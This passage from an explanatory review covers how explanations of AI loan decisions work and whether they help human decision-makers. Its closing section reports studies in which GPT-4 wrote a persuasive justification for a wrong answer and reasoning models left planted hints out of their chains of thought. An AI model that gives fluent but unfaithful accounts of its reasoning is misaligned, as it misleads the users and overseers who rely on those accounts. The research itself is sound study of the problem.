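Haag (2026) uses a similar scheme in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, matching attributions to the question "why?", counterfactuals to "how to?" and examples to "what else?".

### Dividing the score among the inputs

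The attribution in the table uses Shapley values, which split among the inputs the difference between the caterer's risk and the average. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised the method in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its partners.

Someone who knows nothing about her would estimate her risk as the average of all four groups, 0.30. If he learns only that her income is low, he averages the bottom row and gets 0.40. If he learns only that her debts are high, he averages the right-hand column and gets 0.50. If he learns both, he gets 0.70. How much each fact adds depends on which he learns first, so the method averages each fact's contribution over both orders.

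| Order | Added by income | Added by debts |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 | 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30 |
| Debts first | 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 0.15 | 0.25 |

The two values add up to 0.40, which is exactly the gap between 0.30 and 0.70. In general, if v(S) is the estimate from a set of known inputs S, the value of input i is

φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(inputs before i, and i) − v(inputs before i)].

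Ten inputs have 3,628,800 possible orders, so software usually relies on shortcuts or samples some of the orders.

The values don't show how the inputs interact. In this model, a low income adds nothing to the risk of people with small debts and 0.40 to the risk of people with large ones. Neither figure can be worked out from the caterer's value of 0.15 for income. The values also depend on whom she is compared with, and different comparisons can give different values that are both correct. The 0.15 is part of the difference between her risk and the average applicant's. When she is compared with the safest applicants, who have higher incomes, small debts and a risk of 0.10, her income accounts for 0.20 of the difference and her debts for 0.40.

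An attribution can mislead people who read it as advice. With a higher income, the caterer's risk would be 30 per cent and the bank would lend to her. But she might subtract 15 points from 70 and conclude that her risk would be 55 per cent, still too high for a loan. An attribution also does not show what causes people to default. If people who apply at midnight default more often, a model may add five points for a midnight application, but applying at noon would not make anyone better able to repay.

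### Finding the smallest change

Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation by the changes in certain inputs that would have produced a different score, with all other inputs held constant. The best one changes as little as possible. To find it, they search for an altered application x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ, of λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where x is the real application, f(x′) is the model's score for the altered one, y′ is the desired score and d measures the distance between the two applications. In practice, the program raises λ in steps until the altered application scores close enough to y′. The search needs no account of the model's inner workings that a layperson could follow.

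The caterer could have got the loan by earning £4,000 more or by owing £5,000 less. Which change is smaller depends on the distance measure d. In pounds, the change in income is smaller. But Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the input's median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance of applicants from the median. If that is £5,000 for income and £10,000 for debts, the change in income becomes 0.8 and the change in debts 0.5, so the change in debts is smaller. Neither measure reflects which change would be easier for her. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, because a bank that shows only one decides which change the applicant will work on.

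They tried the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. For each student, they looked for changes that would have led to an average prediction. With a plain squared distance, and race limited to its two recorded values, one student would have needed an earlier grade average of 8.4 and another −1.6, although the real averages of the five students shown were between 2.4 and 3.7. With the weighted distance, the answers were sensible. For one black student, the counterfactual was being white and scoring 33.5 instead of 28 on the exam.

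That answer revealed the model's use of race, but the counterfactuals for white students changed only their exam scores, even though the same model was used for both groups. A counterfactual that does not change race is therefore no evidence that race did not matter.

Counterfactuals can also be true of the model but useless as reasons. Image classifiers often change their answer after an adversarial perturbation, an alteration too small for a person to see, and Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that finding one is essentially the same calculation as finding a counterfactual. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) treats counterfactuals as embodying Miller's principles of everyday explanation and examines why they produce such adversarial examples in deep networks. A loan model with hundreds of inputs might have approved the caterer if she had asked for £14,980. An analyst would want to know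 that, because it means the model is unstable, but it would not help the caterer understand why she was refused.

Even a sensible counterfactual does not guarantee that she will be approved. If she closes a credit card to reduce her debts, she may also shorten her credit history, which might count against her in a larger model. The bank may also refit the model before she applies again.

### Past cases, rules and percentages

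A program can use the same weighted distance to find similar cases. Suppose the three past borrowers closest to the caterer are at distances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The first earned £26,000, owed £17,000 and defaulted. The second earned £27,000, owed £14,000 and also defaulted. The third earned £24,000, owed £15,000 and repaid.

Three cases are easy to picture but weak evidence. If every such borrower has a 70 per cent risk of default, at least two out of three will still repay about 22 per cent of the time, and the same refusal would look like a mistake. The examples also don't show which similarities affected the model's output. They can include only people to whom the bank lent money, and they resemble the caterer only in what the bank recorded. One of the borrowers who defaulted may have just lost his main customer, which the records would not show.

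Rules are an older kind of explanation. Wachter and colleagues quote one from MYCIN, an early medical expert system: if a bacterium is gram-negative and round (a coccus), there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*. Such a rule is easy to follow because people have already done the difficult part, deciding what should count as evidence. The rule doesn't explain that decision, just as the bank's rule doesn't explain why the line is at £30,000.

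A reader may also take "if" to mean "only if". Some programs produce rules called anchors, which give conditions sufficient to fix the output whatever the other inputs are. An anchor may correctly state that the bank refuses everyone with the caterer's combination of income and debts. It doesn't follow that she would get the loan if she paid off her debts, because in a larger model another rule might still exclude her. In this example, the four-group table is the whole model, so it shows whether she would get the loan.

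A bare confidence figure does not show the reasons for a prediction or how much evidence supports it. If 700 of 1,000 similar borrowers defaulted, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 67 to 73 per cent. If 7 of 10 did, it runs from about 35 to 93 per cent. The officer would see "70 per cent" in both cases. By Miller's account, such a figure is a poor explanation. Yet in the neuroscience test by Yáñez and colleagues, confidence ratings made an expert's judgement worth adding to the machines'. An explanation that satisfies people is therefore not necessarily the information that most improves a decision.

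### Faithful and plausible explanations

A faithful explanation describes what actually produced the output, while a plausible one sounds right to the reader, whether or not it is faithful. The difference matters most for written rationales, because they can include reasons that the model never used.

One way to test a reason is to change the input it mentions and see whether the output changes. The first half of the caterer's rationale, that her borrowing is high for her income, passes this test. If she owed less or earned more, her predicted risk would fall. The second half, about trade slowing, played no part in the score because the model has no information about trade, though a lender might sensibly worry about it. The officer can't tell from reading the rationale which half reflects the model. When a language model writes the rationale, its fluency may make even the invented part persuasive.

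People's own explanations have the same weakness. Hafermalz and Huysman point out that you can recognise a friend in a split second but could hardly explain in detail how you did it, except by working backwards from something like her red hair. A loan officer's note in the file may also give a reason he thought of after deciding.

Selection makes faithfulness harder to achieve. "Your debts are too high" names one cause and is easy to accept. "Your low income counts against you only because your debts are high" is closer to how the model works, but the experiments on simplicity suggest that people would want more evidence before believing it because it is more complicated. Designers who follow Miller's advice to give only a few causes therefore need to check what readers will infer from the short version. Wrong inferences are a separate problem from unfaithfulness, since the Shapley values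 describe the model exactly but can still lead the caterer to expect a refusal where the bank would have approved her.

### Explaining a model afterwards or using a readable one

Haag distinguishes post-hoc methods, which explain a model after it is trained, from intrinsic ones, in which the model itself is simple enough to understand. Many post-hoc methods build a simple approximation of the model around one case. Wachter and colleagues describe a trade-off between how accurate the approximation is, how easy it is to understand and how wide a range of cases it covers.

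In the caterer's case, the weights given to income and debts can depend on the range alone. Within £2,000 of her actual income and debts, the model's output never changes, so an approximation fitted to that range would give both inputs a weight of zero. Within £6,000, both inputs can move her into another group, so both would get some weight. Both approximations would be calculated correctly, but an officer who saw only the first would get a very different idea of the model from one who saw only the second.

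The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should use readable models instead of explaining opaque ones. If an explanation matched the opaque model in every case, it would be that model, so a simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. The bank could give its officers the four-group table without a separate explanation.

*Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) cites four empirical studies that found no clear inverse relation between accuracy and explainability. These findings count against the usual objection to readable models, which is that they are less accurate. DARPA, the US military's research agency, took that view when it set up a programme on explainable AI, and described an "inherent tension" between the two. Rudin has called the trade-off a myth, as Hafermalz and Huysman note.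 A bank therefore shouldn't assume that it has to give up accuracy to use a readable model. It can fit both kinds of model to its own data and measure the difference.

Readable models have other limits. With ten inputs, each divided in two, the table would have 1,024 cells, too many to take in at a glance. People can also misjudge a model that they are able to read. Wachter and colleagues cite a study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which building a model mainly from inputs that people considered fair made it less accurate and slightly more racially biased.

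### Whether accuracy makes explanation unnecessary

Some philosophers think that people worry too much about opaque models. Buijsman describes Alex London's 2019 argument about medicine. Doctors have often used treatments without a theory of why they worked, and people in general explain their own decisions imperfectly, so it would be unfair to hold machines to a higher standard. Where we know little about the underlying causes, choosing a less accurate system because we can explain it means that more patients go undiagnosed or have unnecessary tests.

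Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma extend the argument, holding that a doctor is justified in believing the output of a reliable system even if nobody can explain it. Reliability in their sense requires more than good test results. A program that predicts criminality from photographs of faces would not qualify, because experts know that the shape of a face doesn't indicate criminality. Maya Krishnan argues that explanations aren't needed to detect discrimination either, because an auditor can compare outcomes across groups.

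Buijsman replies on London's own terms. If only outcomes matter, then what counts is the accuracy of the final decision, and in high-stakes settings a person usually stands between the machine and that decision. Take again the 70 per cent officer who adopts 34 per cent of the advice that would correct him and resists 80 per cent of the advice that would mislead him. With an 80 per cent model, he decides 75.4 per cent of files correctly. With a 90 per cent model, and errors still independent, he gets

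0.63 + 0.27 × 0.34 + 0.07 × 0.80 = 77.8 per cent.

The ten-point improvement in the model has improved his decisions by 2.4 points. Now suppose that the bank keeps the 80 per cent model but adds an explanation that raises his adoption of correct advice by nine points, to 43 per cent, the same rise that Schemmer and colleagues found with highlighted words. If he still rejects wrong advice as often as before, he gets 77.5 per cent of decisions right, almost the same as with the better model. If the explanation also made him accept more wrong advice, the gain would be smaller.

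Buijsman's evidence that accurate, opaque systems can make outcomes worse is mixed. He cites the hotel-review experiment, in which people scored 55.5 per cent before seeing the advice of an 86 per cent accurate classifier and 53.9 per cent after it. But the classifier was right on only half of the reviews chosen for that experiment. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's study of 181 recruiters is better evidence, because those with an 85 per cent accurate system put in less effort and did worse than those with a 75 per cent accurate one. This shows that a more accurate system can lead to worse decisions, but not that an explanation would have prevented them. Buijsman concedes that attributions and counterfactuals have brought little or no improvement in most experiments. He thinks this is because they have so far failed to make people understand the systems.

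His other argument, which doesn't depend on how people respond to advice, is that institutions correct their mistakes over time, partly because people contest decisions. The caterer can dispute a wrong figure if she knows what data the bank used, but she can't dispute the reasoning unless she knows what it was. London's argument is strongest when an explanation is meant to help someone choose a treatment, since accuracy may serve that purpose better. It is weaker when someone wants to challenge a result, because she can't tell from a high average accuracy whether the system was wrong about her.

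Buijsman does not conclude that banks and hospitals should give up opaque systems. He accepts that there is no outcome-based case against a system that leads to better final results despite these problems. But he wants people to be able to explain the decision, even if they can't explain the system. In one of his examples, a health insurer's system automatically pays claims that score high enough and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without its advice. Anyone whose claim is refused can then get reasons from the employee who refused it.

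A bank could do the same by letting its model approve applicants but never refuse them. But an officer who knows that the model did not approve the caterer may be more inclined to refuse her. If so, the model has affected the decision, and an explanation that mentions only her income and debts omits that influence.

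## How decision-makers read, check and use explanations

An explanation can't improve a decision if the officer doesn't read it. In the earlier calculation, explanations raised his accuracy from 75.4 to 77.5 per cent, but only if he read them on every file. If he read them on only 45 per cent of files, his accuracy would be 76.3 per cent. He also has to understand what he reads, check it where he can, and give it the right weight alongside the other evidence.

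### Choosing not to look

In a lending experiment, about 45 per cent of participants chose to see the explanations offered. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, had people act as loan officers for a private US lender, with real $10,000 loans at stake. Rand's *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (2026) reports that the 2,512 participants reviewed pairs of loan requests from unemployed people online. They saw each borrower's income, race, gender and family size. A model gave one borrower less than a 10 per cent chance of default and the other more than 90 per cent. Participants could follow the model and fund only the safer borrower, or override it and fund both.

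Participants could also choose what to look at before deciding. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80 per cent looked at the model's prediction, far more than looked at the explanation. Some participants earned a fixed 50 cents, while others earned a dollar if the loan was repaid. According to Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of Chan's paper, those whose pay depended on repayment were more likely to look at the prediction but 8.8 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation. The gap in skipping explanations nearly disappeared when arbitrary details replaced the borrowers' demographic details.

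Chan interprets this as wilful ignorance. Someone who doesn't know that the model penalised a borrower for her race can follow it and collect the bonus with a clearer conscience. The disappearing gap supports this interpretation, because a general dislike of extra reading would have affected both versions. But the bonus changed the skipping rate by only about nine percentage points, and more than half of participants skipped the explanation, so most of the skipping must have another cause, such as lack of interest.

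Explanations that revealed bias changed some decisions. When participants learned that race and gender had raised a borrower's predicted risk, they were 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the two borrowers equally. Altiorem gives the relative increase as 40.6 per cent, which implies a rise from about 18 to 26 per cent, so most people still followed the model. Chan also let third parties cut the pay of participants who had a stake in repayment and accepted biased recommendations. The cuts were 51 per cent larger for those who had chosen not to find out about the bias, so the third parties did not accept ignorance as an excuse.

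People may also skip an explanation because they don't see what it would add to their own knowledge. In a second experiment, a model labelled a loan high risk, and participants said how much they would pay to learn whether a two-year gap in the borrower's employment was the reason. The experimenters then told them that the borrower had spent the gap on a full-time professional course. Before this news, the explanation had little practical value, because someone who thinks a gap is a bad sign would believe the label whether or not it rested on the gap. The news made the explanation more valuable, because that person should now distrust the label if it rests on the gap and keep it otherwise. Yet the amount participants would pay fell by 25.6 per cent. It rose, by 23.7 per cent, only when the experimenters took them through the reasoning. The officer who knows about the plumber's maintenance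 contract is in the same position, since he can use that knowledge properly only if he finds out what her score was based on.

### Reading without understanding

People often think they understand an explanation better than they do. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, and then to write out how each one works. People rated their understanding lower afterwards. In 2021, Michael Chromik and colleagues found a similar drop when people without technical training studied Shapley explanations and then answered questions about the model.

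Technical training doesn't reliably prevent people from misreading explanations or trusting them too much. Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists at work and surveyed 197 more for *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020). The participants used either charts of Shapley values or a generalised additive model, a readable model that adds up a separate curve for each input. Few could accurately describe what the charts showed, and many trusted the tools too much. Some took a polished chart as a sign that the model was sound, although the software produces equally polished charts for bad models.

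In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) tested whether interpretability tools help by giving them to some of 119 machine-learning practitioners. Those with the tools spent about a fifth as much time on the task as those without, and were 17 per cent less accurate about the data and the model. The paper attributes this to bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough. A chart may supply such an answer before the reader has examined the data.

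Simplifying a model can help people understand it without helping them judge when to overrule it, although many designers had assumed that understanding would be enough. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021), people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Some could see the model's inputs and their weights, while others saw only its prediction. People who could see the workings of a simple, two-input model were better at anticipating its predictions. But they did not follow it more closely when doing so would have helped them, and seeing a model's inputs and weights made people worse at noticing its large mistakes. The researchers suspected that the extra figures distracted people from an apartment's unusual features.

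Asking people which explanation they like doesn't show whether they understood it. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), participants favoured explanations that were easy to accept given what they already believed. In the loan task, many said confidently that employment or income was critical, with comments such as "income matters". A loan officer may therefore prefer an explanation that confirms what he already thinks.

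Other experiments suggest that many people barely process the content of explanations. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022), people who received a recommendation with an explanation did not learn about the task, though they might have if they had worked through the reasons.

### Checking the answer

Early experiments made explanations look more useful than they were. People given advice with explanations often decided better than people alone, but in many of these studies the machine was much more accurate than the people, so anything that persuaded them to follow it would have raised their scores. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the machine were about equally good. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, and answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. People working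 with the machine did better than either alone, but they did about as well when shown only the machine's answer and its confidence as when also shown an explanation. Explanations made people more likely to accept the machine's answer whether it was right or wrong.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes a reason for such results. It argues that an explanation helps with a decision only as far as it lets the person verify the answer, and that most explanations describe the machine's reasoning instead. Suppose a machine says that a maze has a route to the exit. Without an explanation, the person must either trust the machine or solve the maze herself. If the machine draws the route, she can trace it in seconds and see whether it goes through a wall.

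Even a poor machine can help if its errors are obvious. Fok and Weld imagine someone who can correctly sort 80 per cent of a set of pictures into 1,000 categories. She works with a machine that is right only 10 per cent of the time, but its explanations always let her see whether it is right. She accepts its correct answers and solves the other cases herself, so her accuracy is

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82 per cent.

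The pair achieves synergy although the machine would be nearly useless alone.

Fok and Weld's review lists 29 study-task combinations. In 24 of them, the explanation did not allow verification. Twenty-one of these showed no synergy, and in the other three, people also achieved synergy without the explanations. All five combinations with verifiable explanations showed synergy. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were public. A fairer test would have someone classify them before the experiment.

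Loan decisions are a hard case for this theory. Nobody can verify today that the plumber will repay, because that depends partly on events that haven't happened. The officer can check the inputs and may find, for example, that the plumber has already paid off a £5,000 card balance that the program counted. Correcting that error may change the score, but it doesn't show that the new score is right. An attribution may also expose a serious flaw, as when a program that diagnoses lung cancer highlights a mark outside the lung, but such obvious errors are rare. A sensible explanation can accompany a wrong answer, and a bad explanation can tempt the reader to reject a right one.

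On this view, for a single decision, it matters more that an explanation is verifiable than that it is faithful. A machine could find an answer by one method and justify it by another, and the justification would still be useful if the reader could confirm it. But an analyst who wants to repair the model needs to know which method it used.

Even when people can check an answer, they may not think it worth the effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat over-reliance as a choice that responds to costs and benefits. In a simplified version, let q be the chance that the advice is wrong, B the value of a correct answer and C the cost of checking. If checking always leads to the correct answer, it is worthwhile when

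qB > C.

If a machine is wrong 20 per cent of the time, checking its answer is worth up to 10 cents of effort when the bonus for a correct decision is 50 cents, but only up to a fifth of a cent when the bonus is one cent. An explanation can make checking worthwhile by reducing the effort it takes, though it can't reduce that effort much if the task is already easy.

The researchers tested the idea with mazes with four possible exits. A simulated machine gave the right exit 80 per cent of the time, close to the 83.5 per cent that people achieved alone in a pilot. They defined over-reliance as agreeing with the machine when it was wrong.

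| What the researchers varied | Participants | Effect on over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the maze, with or without a highlighted path | 340 | The path reduced it in the largest mazes, but not in small or medium ones |
| Path highlighted on the maze or written out as a list of turns | 340 | Higher with the written path, which was no better than no explanation |
| Colour change where the path crossed a wall | 15 saw this version | None of the participants over-relied |
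| Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer | 114 | Lower with the larger bonus |

Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted that the path would also help in medium mazes, so we can't tell in advance from their account how hard a task must be for an explanation to help. The design also favoured explanations, because the machine's path ran through a wall whenever its answer was wrong. A list of factors behind a loan score contains no such visible sign of error. The experiments do show that explanations don't inevitably make people over-rely on a machine. They also suggest that an officer would need a quick way to check something relevant and a reason to bother, and an officer with forty files waiting may have neither.

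### How an explanation changes the weight of other evidence

Explanations also change how people use the other information in a case. *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) reports two studies in which people decided without help, with predictions only, or with predictions and feature-based explanations. Laypeople played an abstract investment game, and property professionals estimated listing prices for real German apartments. Explanations drew people's attention to the highlighted features and changed their ideas about which features mattered. An early version of the paper (2021) reported that users gave the highlighted information more weight than the prediction.

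*(Tho)roughly Explained*, a summary by SAFE, the Frankfurt institute where part of the team worked, describes a confirmation bias. Users adopted patterns that agreed with their existing beliefs more readily than patterns that contradicted them, and tended to apply what they had learned to other areas. Suppose a loan officer already thinks that builders are bad risks. If "trade: building" appears near the top of one applicant's list of factors, he may become more certain and apply the belief to applicants the model hasn't scored. An explanation that lists income first may do little to change his mind.

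Incorrect explanations can cause similar damage even when the advice is right. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Philipp Spitzer and colleagues (2024) paired correct advice with incorrect explanations in an experiment with 160 participants. Participants learned faulty reasoning and did worse when they later worked without the machine. The explanations also made person and machine perform worse together. A bank that tested only whether its model's scores were right would not notice if its officers were learning faulty reasoning from the explanations.

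### The average effect on accuracy

Haag estimated the average effect of explanations by combining results from 27 articles in which people chose between two options. He compared explained advice with no advice in one analysis, and with the same kind of advice without an explanation in another.

| Comparison | Effect size (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explained advice against no advice | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
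| Explained advice against advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, studies with low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, studies with some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| The same, studies with high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

If the spread between officers is 12 percentage points, as in the earlier loan example, 0.52 is about six points of accuracy and 0.09 is about one. Most of the six points come from the machine's prediction, which a person with no support doesn't have. The one-point difference measures what the explanation adds, because it compares explained advice with unexplained advice.

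Even that one point may be an overestimate, because studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger benefits. A study has a higher risk if, for example, the researchers don't say how they assigned people to groups, or drop participants afterwards. The effect was 0.28 in the high-risk studies and a statistically insignificant 0.05 in those with the lowest risk. The 0.28 is uncertain because it comes from only four studies, but when Haag left them out, the overall effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant by the usual standard. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) had earlier combined nine articles in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* and also found an effect of 0.07, too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

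When Haag removed five unusual estimates, the average effect stayed at about 0.10 and most of the variation between studies disappeared. Explanations therefore seem to have made little difference in almost all the remaining experiments. This is some evidence that the small average is not the result of large benefits in some experiments offsetting harm in others.

The choice of explanation did not clearly matter either. Compared with advice alone, the effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Only the effect for attributions was statistically significant, but this doesn't show that they are the best type, because the differences between the three could easily be due to chance. Fok and Weld give the example of highlighting, which can settle where Albert Einstein was born if the highlighted sentence comes from a trusted source, but can't settle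 whether a reviewer liked a film, since the reviewer may take back the highlighted praise in the next paragraph. Haag similarly suggests that an explanation has to fit the task, although he could not test this with his data.

The October 2026 release of *AutoAnalysis* found larger gains over people working alone when the AI explained its output, which seems to conflict with Haag's estimate. But it compared experiments that had explanations with other experiments that didn't, and the AI's accuracy may have differed between them. If the AI were right 85 per cent of the time in the experiments with explanations and 75 per cent of the time in the others, the first group would probably show larger gains even if nobody read an explanation. Haag's second analysis avoids this problem by comparing people with and without explanations in the same experiment. The *AutoAnalysis* result was also exploratory,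 so it is a reason for further experiments rather than evidence against Haag's estimate.

### Experts and lay readers

Expertise in a subject should make explanations easier to check, but it doesn't guarantee that people use them better. A radiologist knows that a mark outside the lung is not a sign of lung cancer, while a layperson may not know where the lung ends. Yet the property professionals in the study by Bauer and colleagues shifted their attention towards highlighted features, as the laypeople did. Fok and Weld's list includes an experiment on sepsis treatment in which explanations produced no synergy. Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026) reports an experiment with 228 experienced evaluators of innovation proposals, in which written explanations made the advice more persuasive but did not improve the evaluators' accuracy.

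Expertise in models is different from expertise in lending. The data scientists surveyed in 2020 misread the charts even though they knew about models, and a loan officer who knows about borrowers may never have seen a Shapley value. To catch an error, he needs to understand how the chart explains the score and judge whether that explanation makes sense for this borrower. Most studies did not report participants' familiarity with AI, so Haag could not test whether it changes the effect. For now, a bank can't assume that results from online volunteers will apply to its staff, or that its staff will do better. Professional loan officers decided more accurately and fairly in a field experiment described in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), but the researchers had encouraged them to question the machine's advice, which is a different intervention from explaining it.

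### Whether explanations make decisions fairer

In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024), Jakob Schoeffer, Maria De-Arteaga and Niklas Kühl tested whether explanations help people notice that a model treats groups differently. Participants read short biographies and predicted each person's occupation with a model's help. Some explanations highlighted words relevant to the job, while others highlighted irrelevant words plainly linked to gender.

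When the explanation highlighted gendered words, participants thought the machine was less fair and overrode more of the recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. When it highlighted words that seemed relevant to the job, they accepted more of the stereotyped errors. Neither kind of explanation helped them tell right recommendations from wrong ones. The explanations changed how often participants followed the machine, and whether this made the outcome fairer depended on which errors the machine made. A designer could make the same decisions look fairer by choosing a model that relies on less obviously gendered words.

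*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) studied a loan task in which participants judged whether applicants would repay on time. In some versions the bias came directly from gender, and in others it came indirectly, through a proxy such as university or occupation that is correlated with gender. Explanations helped participants notice the direct bias but not the indirect bias, and tended to make them agree more with the biased predictions in both cases. Telling participants about the bias and the correlation helped them with the indirect bias.

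These results fit with Chan's. More people treated the borrowers equally when his explanations stated outright that race and gender had raised the predicted risk. An officer who reads that "occupation: nursery assistant" lowered an applicant's score gets no such warning. Occupation looks like an ordinary reason to approve or refuse a loan. To suspect a problem, the officer would need to know that most applicants with that job are women and how their scores compare with those of men on similar pay.

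## Written explanations from language models

A language model could write equally sensible paragraphs for refusing the nursery assistant a loan and for approving it. The bank computes Shapley values and counterfactuals from its scoring model, but a written explanation can read well without being based on that model.

*LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024) gives an example of a model defending a wrong answer. The task was to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). The first sentence described two young boys throwing pebbles from a dirt path into a body of water. The second said that two boys were throwing pebbles into a body of water, which plainly follows. GPT-4 justified "neutral" by writing that the second sentence was accurate but left out details such as the boys' clothes and the path. It judged whether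 the second sentence was complete instead of whether it followed from the first. GPT-4 also correctly dismissed "contradiction" as clearly wrong, which makes the rest of its explanation sound more reliable. A reader can spot the switch by comparing the two sentences, but a loan officer who has to check an explanation against a thick file may miss a similar one.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

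Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text may not be a faithful record of how the answer arose, even though it looks like one. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) warns that it can include invented reasons and can leave out something that affected the answer.

Researchers test for omissions by planting a hint. Suppose a bank asks a language model about the caterer twice, and the second time adds a note that the branch manager expects a refusal. If the answer changes from "approve" to "refuse", the note probably caused the change. A faithful chain of thought would mention the note, but the model may write only about the caterer's debts. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that models failed to mention several kinds of hint that had changed their answers. According to *From Decorative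 to Load-Bearing* (2026), a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length before answering, mentioned their reliance on hints less than 20 per cent of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison, using only one kind of hint, in which reasoning models were still much more faithful than ordinary ones.

A model may still need the written steps to solve a hard problem. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* tests this by inserting errors into the steps and checking whether the rest of the response goes wrong. If the model reaches the same conclusion anyway, it did not rely on the steps. How much the steps matter depends on the difficulty of the task. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method that puts into words what the network's layers compute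 as the model writes. A classifier then uses these descriptions to detect where the stated reasoning becomes unfaithful. An analyst with access to the model's internals could use this method, but a loan officer who sees only the written steps could not.

### Prose against probabilities

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared prose with other kinds of support in three experiments on science and engineering students, who earned money for each correct answer.

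The first experiment separated the effect of the machine's answer from that of its explanation. Twenty-seven master's students solved up to 16 visual puzzles, choosing the missing picture in a grid. They gave their own answer, saw the machine's and could revise, then saw an explanation and could revise again. The explanation was either prose or a heatmap of the parts of the picture that had most influenced the machine. Accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent after the machine's answer, then stayed about the same (48.8 per cent) after the explanation. Confidence, measured on a five-point scale, barely moved after the machine's answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

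In the second experiment, 100 students, in five groups of 20, each attempted ten hard puzzles. One group worked alone and got 24.6 per cent right. The other four saw the machine's answer, either alone or with a prose explanation, a heatmap or the machine's probability for each option. The researchers chose six puzzles that the machine got right and four that it got wrong. A third experiment, with 80 students, used logic questions from the law-school admission test, with the same proportions of right and wrong machine answers, and added a group who read explanations written by human experts.

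| Task and support | Agreed when the machine was right | Found the right answer when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, with prose | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, with probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic, with model's prose | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Logic, with experts' prose | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Logic, with probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

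(The 57.0 per cent follows from the other two figures in its row.)

On the puzzles, people who saw probabilities recovered from the machine's errors more than twice as often as people who read prose. An early abstract of the paper described a "Persuasion Paradox", in which fluent explanations raise confidence and reliance without reliably improving accuracy. The August 2026 revision drops the term, reports that recovery did not differ significantly across the four kinds of support (p = .055), and concludes that no single kind suits every task.

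### What the revision teaches

The two percentages are less decisive than they look. Each group had 20 people and each person saw four wrong answers, so 16.2 and 37.5 per cent are 13 and 30 answers out of 80. They are also the lowest and highest of four results, so the gap between them is partly luck. A p-value of .055 means that if the kind of support made no difference, chance would produce differences at least this large about one time in eighteen. The result doesn't show that the four kinds are equally good either, because an experiment this small could easily miss a real difference.

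Even a significant result would not have isolated the effect of prose. The prose group saw answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general language model, while the probability group saw answers from DCNet, a network built for such puzzles. The two models may have failed on different puzzles, some easier for people than others. The probabilities also showed which other options DCNet rated as likely, so students who doubted its first choice had a clue to the right one. Students who doubted Claude's answer had to solve the puzzle themselves.

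The ranking also depends on how often the machine is wrong, which the researchers set at 40 per cent. If people's rates of agreement and recovery stayed the same with a machine that was right 80 per cent of the time, the prose group would score

0.8 × 84.2 + 0.2 × 16.2 = 70.6 per cent,

and the probability group 68.1 per cent. Prose would come out ahead whenever the machine was right more than about 72 per cent of the time. A bank with an 80 per cent model would thus draw the opposite conclusion from the same behaviour.

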